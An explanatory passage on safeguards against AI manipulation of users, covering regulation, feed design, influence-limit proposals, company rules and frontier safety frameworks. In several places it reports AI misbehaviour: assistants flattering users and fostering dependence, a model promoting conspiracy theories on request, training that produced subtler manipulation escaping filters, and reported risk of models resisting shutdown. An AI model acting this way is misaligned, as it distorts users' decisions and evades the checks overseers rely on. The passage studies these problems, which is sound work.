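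Data protection law also applies to companion chatbots. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind one of them, Replika, €5 million, partly because it lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and did not reliably check their age. The European Commission stresses that a practice Article 5 does not prohibit may still break other laws. For now those laws are easier for regulators to enforce, because it is much easier to prove that a company failed to check users' ages than that it distorted their decisions.

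### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules, in force since July 2026, apply to AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to make clear that the user was not talking to a person, remind anyone who had used the service for two hours straight to take a break, and let people leave easily. It also banned providers from making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of human company a design goal, and from using emotional traps to lead people into unreasonable decisions.

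A rule about design goals would cover some conduct that Article 5 of the AI Act does not. If a company had trained Ana's assistant to make her rely on it, the regulator could act before she lost money. But a developer whose assistant flattered users by accident could still say that dependence was never the goal, so purpose would still be hard to prove.

The draft also expected providers to recognise extreme emotions and signs of dependence, which means monitoring intimate conversations, and it required training data to reflect core socialist values. A regulator with those powers can protect users from a company's influence while influencing them itself. Strict limits have another drawback, which Xu and colleagues raise about restrictions in general. People who lose a warm companion on a regulated service don't necessarily find human support, and some move to freely available models, which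 regulators can barely monitor.

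## Safeguards in design, training and testing

A regulator can fine a company for what a feed or an assistant did, but the company's engineers decide what the system rewards. Many proposed safeguards therefore change the system itself, by altering the signals used to rank a feed, limiting how far the feed may shift someone's tastes, or changing the feedback used to train an assistant. Others require a model to pass tests before release. Each safeguard addresses a particular fault, so one that would have improved Ana's feed might not have stopped the assistant from flattering her.

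### Feeds that ask people what they want

Engagement signals often miss second-order desires. The simplest remedy Brown considers is for a platform to survey its users about whether they want more varied content, or whether they mainly come for news, and use the answers to rank their feeds.

How much a survey changes what users see depends on its weight in the ranking formula. In the scoring example, the clip of the man throwing away his office pass beat the bookkeeper's post by 2.10 to 1.30. Suppose the platform adds a term for the probability that Ana would say she wants more posts like this one, and estimates it at 0.6 for the bookkeeper's post and 0.2 for the clip. Each unit of weight adds 0.4 more to the post's score than to the clip's, so the post ranks first only if the weight is above 2. At a weight of 1, Ana would still see the clip first, even though the company could truthfully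 say that it listens to its users.

The best evidence for this safeguard is Milli and colleagues' experiment, in which timelines built from stated preferences contained less anger but also fewer posts from political opponents. A single survey doesn't show how people would fare with such a feed for a year. People may also state the preferences they would like to have, such as a taste for documentaries, and then switch to a different app when the feed follows them.

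Conversational recommenders would let users explain themselves in more detail. Ana could tell the feed that she enjoys furniture restoration but has seen enough resignations, which she can't express with any button. Brown also discusses a proposal by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar for an assistant that finds suitable content and brings it to users, so they wouldn't need to open the social media app. This would remove the platform's incentive to hold Ana's attention, but she would depend instead on the assistant and whatever tendencies it acquired in training.

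Research on existing controls suggests that many users see no point in them. Brown replies that this research covers buttons such as "see fewer posts like this", not newer, more ambitious designs. He is right, but this also means there is little evidence on whether users would find those designs useful.

### Independent ranking services

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has proposed letting other organisations do the ranking, an approach usually called middleware. A user could, for example, connect her account to a filter from a group of universities that vouches for the reliability of its sources. This addresses the concentration of power that worried Benn and Lazar, because no single company would decide what everyone saw.

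Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X showed that outsiders can reorder a feed without the platform's help. A lasting service would be harder to run. The legal scholar Daphne Keller, who is sympathetic to the idea, has asked who would pay for it and how it could rank posts by a user's friends without seeing data that the friends never agreed to share. A service funded by advertising would have the same reason as the platform to keep Ana watching. A political party or a sect could also offer its own filter, and its members might gladly choose it.

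### Explanations that name the similarity

Farah misread why she was seeing conservative posts, so more control over the feed wouldn't have helped her. Brown's remedy is to explain what makes users "similar" and, if the system used both behaviour and location, how much each counted.

Engineers can produce such explanations in two ways. They can generate a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method examines a finished recommendation and gives a reason for it. This works with existing recommenders, but the stated reason may not match what the system computed. They can also avoid this mismatch by building the recommender from models that people can interpret directly, though Brown acknowledges that engineers still lack the means to explain the most sophisticated recommenders. For now, a platform may have to choose between an explanation that might be inaccurate and a simpler recommender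 that predicts less well.

### Too much control

Brown also warns that control can get in the way of self-discovery. If Spotify had always asked Ellie House what she wanted to hear, she would probably never have requested the "sapphic" playlist that helped her question her sexuality. In January, Ana would have requested recipes and perhaps some gardening. If her attachment to security was really her father's, a feed that showed her only what she requested would have left it unchanged.

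He proposes controls that still group users by similarity but show them the grouping. A survey might tell a user that she often engages with posts popular among LGBTQ+ people and ask whether she would like more. However, such a message could expose someone who shares a phone with her family. A label can also influence people, as it did Farah, who changed her life because of one she had only imagined. A platform could reduce both risks by naming the posts that led to the grouping and letting the user decide what they have in common.

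### A limit on influence

None of these controls directly limits how much a system changes someone. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose such a limit in *Constructive Alignment*. They think systems that interact with people inevitably shape what those people want, so developers should control this influence instead of pretending to avoid it.

Their limit compares two policies, meaning two rules for what the system does next. One is the policy the company wants to use, π. The other is a baseline, π₀, which stands for how the person's preferences would otherwise have developed. At each time t, the gap between them is:

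Δ(t) = d(expected preferences under π, expected preferences under π₀)

Here d is some measure of distance. The policy is allowed only if the gaps add up to no more than a total budget, B, and no single gap exceeds a cap, δ.

Suppose we could measure how much Ana values security on a scale from 0 to 100. She starts at 80, and without the feed she would fall by a point a month. The budget is 20 and the cap is 8.

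| Month | Baseline | Strong feed | Gap | Mild feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 79 | 75 | 4 | 76 | 3 |
| 2 | 78 | 68 | 10 | 73 | 5 |
| 3 | 77 | 60 | 17 | 71 | 6 |
| Total | | | 31 | | 14 |

The strong feed exceeds the cap in the second month and the budget by the third. The mild feed meets both conditions, though it also leaves Ana caring less about security than she otherwise would.

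Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline at each step. A feed with gaps of 8, 6 and 6 would pass despite moving Ana 8 points in a single month, while one with gaps of 3, 6 and 9 would fail in the third month despite never adding more than 3 points at a time. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

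The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. A lasting gap of one point would use up a budget of 20 in 20 months and exceed it in the next, while a much larger change that soon faded might fit within it. Because the formula compares expected preferences, opposite changes can cancel out. If a feed was equally likely to raise Ana's score by 20 points or lower it by 20, the expected gap would be zero. A developer could fix this by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes instead of the average.

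### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline is harder to fix, because it requires judging which influences are normal. Suppose the baseline is a chronological feed instead of no feed, and Ana already follows several people who have left their jobs. On that feed, her score might fall from 80 to 77, 73 and 68. The strong feed still takes her to 60, but its gaps from the new baseline are only 2, 5 and 8, which total 15, so it passes.

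Kanwal and Tran suggest the right baseline depends on the setting. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor, since comparing the system with no teaching at all wouldn't be sensible. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention fails where someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A limit measured against that baseline would restrict a system that helped a gambler stop, and the better the system worked, the stricter the restriction would be. The same would be true of a feed that freed Ana from her father's anxiety.

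Their other constraints are partly meant to deal with this. One requires that the person, looking back at the end, doesn't reject how things went. This relies on the preferences she ends up with, so it is open to the objection about manufactured endorsement. Another requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences, which would help Ana if the clips gave her a false idea of how often new businesses survive.

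The proposal is a formal sketch, and Kanwal and Tran haven't tested it on people or in a simulation. No one can observe a person's values directly, so a company would have to estimate them from what she writes and clicks on. To enforce the limit, the company would need a detailed record of what Ana cares about most, and a manipulator would want the same record.

### A penalty instead of a limit

Carroll and colleagues' earlier method reduces a recommender's reward when it moves people away from preferences that the researchers treat as safe. They treated two sets of preferences as safe, people's initial tastes and the tastes they would develop under a recommender that chose at random. In their simulation, the penalised recommender avoided manipulative shifts and still produced engagement.

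A penalty won't prevent a shift in the user's tastes if the system gains enough from it. In the example of items A and B, changing the user's tastes earned the system 1.4 instead of 1.2, so any penalty above 0.2 would have stopped it. If the new tastes had earned 1.5 at the second step instead of 0.9, the total would have been 2.0, and a penalty of 0.3 would no longer have been enough. Kanwal and Tran's limit would rule out the shift however much it earned. But a penalty discourages all unwanted influence, including influence that a limit would allow. A developer could use both.

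Both methods need a baseline, and later work by Carroll and colleagues shows how hard it is to avoid judging which preferences count. As Kanwal and Tran describe it, one cautious rule accepts only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, and often few other policies do. Since almost any useful advice would look bad to some possible future Ana, an assistant that followed the rule could seldom help her.

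### Training on later judgment

A common proposal for assistants is to stop rewarding whatever pleases people immediately. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues (2025) had raters judge advice only after seeing its simulated outcome, such as whether a product really had the feature a shopper wanted. In tests on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, this method produced assistants that served users better than those trained on immediate ratings. In theory, it can help even when the model itself predicts the outcomes, because the rater no longer has to rely on the impression the answer gave her.

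This addresses the fault in Ana's flattering assistant more directly than a warning label does. A rater who saw her accounts after two years of self-employment would care less about how encouraging the assistant had been. But simulating Ana's life two years ahead would be mostly guesswork, unlike checking whether a product has a feature. If a company waited for real outcomes instead, it would hear mainly from people who still used the assistant.

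The assistant could also corrupt Ana's later judgment, since she might thank it in two years because it had changed what she valued. A developer could reduce this problem by asking her at the start what kind of help she wants, then asking later whether she got it. Kanwal and Tran mention the related option of asking for endorsement over a period instead of once at the end. Neither method would catch every case, but it would be harder for a system to satisfy Ana's judgment at several times than at one.

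Filtering out bad answers during training can backfire. Williams and Carroll trained models on simulated users' ratings and used other language models to remove problematic replies. The filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The training there still rewarded approval, so the model learned ways to get it that the filter missed.

### Helping users clarify their values

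An assistant can also help someone work out what she wants before it advises her. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants through practical goals to a person's identity and deepest values, which can conflict. Someone who works longer hours to support her family may damage the family life she was working for. An assistant might ask Ana why she wants security. If she wants a steady income for the mortgage, savings might do as well as the payroll office. If she says her father would worry, she may want to think about that instead.

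Psychologists have found that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, and that the wording affects the result. In one experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. Asking Ana what she would regret not trying encourages her to leave, so an assistant should also ask what she would miss, which encourages her to stay. It could also vary the order of the questions between users so that it doesn't push everyone the same way.

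In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) propose related safeguards for people who use AI to make decisions at work. The safeguards are to decide in advance which tasks belong to the person and which to the system, warn people when an output may be unreliable, build in time for reflection, and add some friction before important choices. They point out that a radiologist can see when a patient has spoiled a scan by breathing, but an AI system seldom gives a comparable sign that it has gone wrong. Ana's assistant could give such a sign by reminding her that it knows about her manager only from her complaints.

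There is some evidence for the fault Buijsman and colleagues describe. Students who reviewed each other's work wrote better comments with an AI tool, but their comments became shorter and more generic when researchers took the tool away. Buijsman and colleagues don't think every such loss matters, since a programmer who can no longer code alone may still achieve more of what she wants. Losing control over one's values is worse. Warnings can also fail because systems can be wrong while reporting high confidence, and a user may then relax when she should be checking.

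### Showing several views

If an assistant presents the case for staying as well as the case for leaving, a selection of true facts is less likely to mislead Ana. The experiment with number sequences also supports showing people evidence that was not selected to please them.

Showing several views doesn't guarantee that the important ones are included. In Kim and colleagues' study, models left out many human arguments even when the researchers asked for variety. Balance can also mislead by giving a weak case as much space as a strong one, especially on factual questions. Users may also prefer an assistant that agrees with them, so if a company adds this safeguard but still trains on user approval, later training may gradually remove it.

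### Rules of conduct for assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on manipulation and independent thinking. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and it may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to Dowding and Oprea's hypothetical disclosure test, but the constitution applies it to Claude and not to Anthropic.

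The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. Compared with the constitution's general rule, it is therefore more explicit about the kind of one-sided argument that might have misled Ana with true facts. Both documents also tell the assistant not to flatter.

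To protect independent thinking, the constitution asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks with so many people that small nudges could affect a whole society. It accepts that people will rely on Claude, provided they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This condition applies Frankfurt's test to a habit. The Model Spec's guidance on dependence focuses on relationships. It tells the assistant to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself.

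These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, and tests of whether the models comply have given mixed results. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) scored assistants on six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning and refraining from trying to change users' values. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on refraining from trying to change users' values. The benchmark used models to write the tests and grade the answers, and predates Anthropic's current constitution.

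In more recent experiments with real people, Costello and colleagues asked models to promote conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6 did so, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against manipulation, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them. The results show that a published rule may not hold when someone instructs a model to break it, but a single type of request can't show which company's models comply better in general.

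Akbulut and colleagues explain why automatic tests can't show whether an AI system succeeds in manipulating people. Researchers have built benchmarks for dishonesty, manipulative design and willingness to help with unethical persuasion, but manipulation succeeds only if a person changes her mind, and a simulated user may not react as a real one would. A benchmark can show that an assistant tries to make users feel guilty, which is worth knowing before release, but a company needs human participants to learn what effect this has.

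### Manipulation as a reason to delay release

Some companies set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protections. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes one for harmful manipulation. The company introduced this threshold in September 2025, and it remains exploratory in the April 2026 version. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings, making severe, large-scale harm more likely.

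The framework works in steps:

1. Before a new frontier model's first outside release, Google DeepMind tests how close it is to the threshold.
2. An alert level, set below the threshold, gives early warning and leads to a closer assessment.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, the company develops safeguards and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
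4. An internal governance body must accept that argument before the release can go ahead.

The company also recommends protecting such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It doesn't recommend the most expensive protection, because it expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than some other threats and thinks society can defend itself.

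*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind, when asked what it was doing about the risk, pointed to new tests with human participants. Akbulut and colleagues explain that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to measure it, so they have to work with small stakes such as a cash bonus. Deciding whether a model could cause severe harm therefore requires a large extrapolation, which the company makes about its own product. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

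The threshold also wouldn't have protected Ana. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a misuse risk, in which someone uses the model to do harm, but nobody misused the assistant that flattered her. For chemical and biological threats, the framework has a second, lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such threshold for manipulation, so a model that slightly distorted the judgment of millions could stay below the only threshold that applies.

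OpenAI once had a similar rule. The first version of its Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked persuasion and set its highest level at a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category. The company said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for models and products and by investigating influence operations.

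In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this reasoning unconvincing and argued that the need for wider social responses doesn't excuse the company from acting. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

The experiments give OpenAI's position some support. Current assistants are nowhere near convincing almost anyone of anything, and most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. But a company that stops tracking a capability because it is weak today may have no agreed point at which to start again. Tracking affects what a company does. When OpenAI's model Astra came close to the highest cybersecurity threshold in August 2026, the company paused some work and began rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety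 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. The changes described in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern security, monitoring and alignment, not persuasion.

### Longer studies and outside access to data

Neither framework requires a company to find out how months of ordinary use affect people's values. A suitable study would randomly assign some users a less flattering version of an assistant and follow all participants for a year or more. At the start, researchers would ask participants what they valued and what kinds of influence they would accept. At the end, researchers would explain how the versions differed and see whether participants stood by their changed views. Reducing flattery for the experimental group would be easier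 to justify ethically than increasing it.

A study comparing the neutral and flattering versions would have to be large. Suppose 9% of users who are thinking of leaving their jobs resign after using the neutral version and 12% after using the flattering one. Researchers would need about 1,600 such users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Hardly anyone outside the company could find these users or control which version they used.

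Outside access also matters because independent researchers, given the data from OpenAI's test of its flattering update, might have asked more than whether users liked it. European law already lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, but conversations with assistants are more intimate than posts in a feed. A safer arrangement would let outsiders choose the questions and inspect the methods while the company returned only totals, much as Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations through summaries. The outsiders would have to trust that the company had analysed the right records, unless an auditor could check a sample.

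### Whether protecting autonomy becomes paternalism

Every safeguard here depends on someone's view of good influence, and usually not the user's. An influence limit treats Ana's old values as the standard. A reflective assistant makes her answer questions when she wanted a resignation letter. If a company may override her requests on the grounds that it knows what she would want on reflection, it is governing her life in the name of her autonomy.

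Kanwal and Tran's proposal is open to this complaint. Their system is meant to improve a person's "true experienced well-being", which includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, and they think it may sometimes need to intervene against preferences that arise from addiction or injustice. Public health campaigns are a reasonable precedent, since they try to change people's desire to smoke and few people object. But a health ministry answers to voters, who can argue with it in public. If a company privately decided that Ana's love of security was a symptom of her upbringing and adjusted her feed to treat it, it would wrong her even if it was right about the cause.

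Defenders of safeguards can answer that no neutral option exists. A feed has to rank posts somehow and an assistant has to adopt some manner, so removing a safeguard leaves Ana subject to whatever the company would otherwise have rewarded. This is a good reply to the claim that a system without safeguards simply respects her choices, but it doesn't show that any particular safeguard does.

A useful test of a safeguard is whether it restricts the company or the user. Training an assistant not to praise opposite plans with equal warmth takes a method away from the company without removing any option Ana had chosen. Blocking clips about resignations because she might be too easily swayed restricts her. Friction falls in between. Ana can easily ignore a suggestion to sleep on it before sending the letter, but she can't ignore a compulsory delay, which would be inappropriate for an adult making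 a lawful choice about her own job.

Users could also set many of the safeguards themselves. Ana might cap her evening viewing, ask the assistant to argue against her, or tell it that today she only wants encouragement. Its praise would then mislead her much less, because she would know why she was getting it. Enoch's idea of sovereignty supports leaving these decisions to her. But people who doubt their own judgment are less likely to change a setting, so the defaults will matter most for the most easily influenced users. A company should choose defaults that it could explain to those users without embarrassment, and let them switch off what they don't want.

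Children and people in an acute crisis may need protections that they can't switch off. These protections should address specific dangers, such as encouragement of self-harm, and not the general direction of the user's values. This caution is needed because an assistant can support users' agency well in other ways and still be too ready to correct their values, as HumanAgencyBench found with Anthropic's models.
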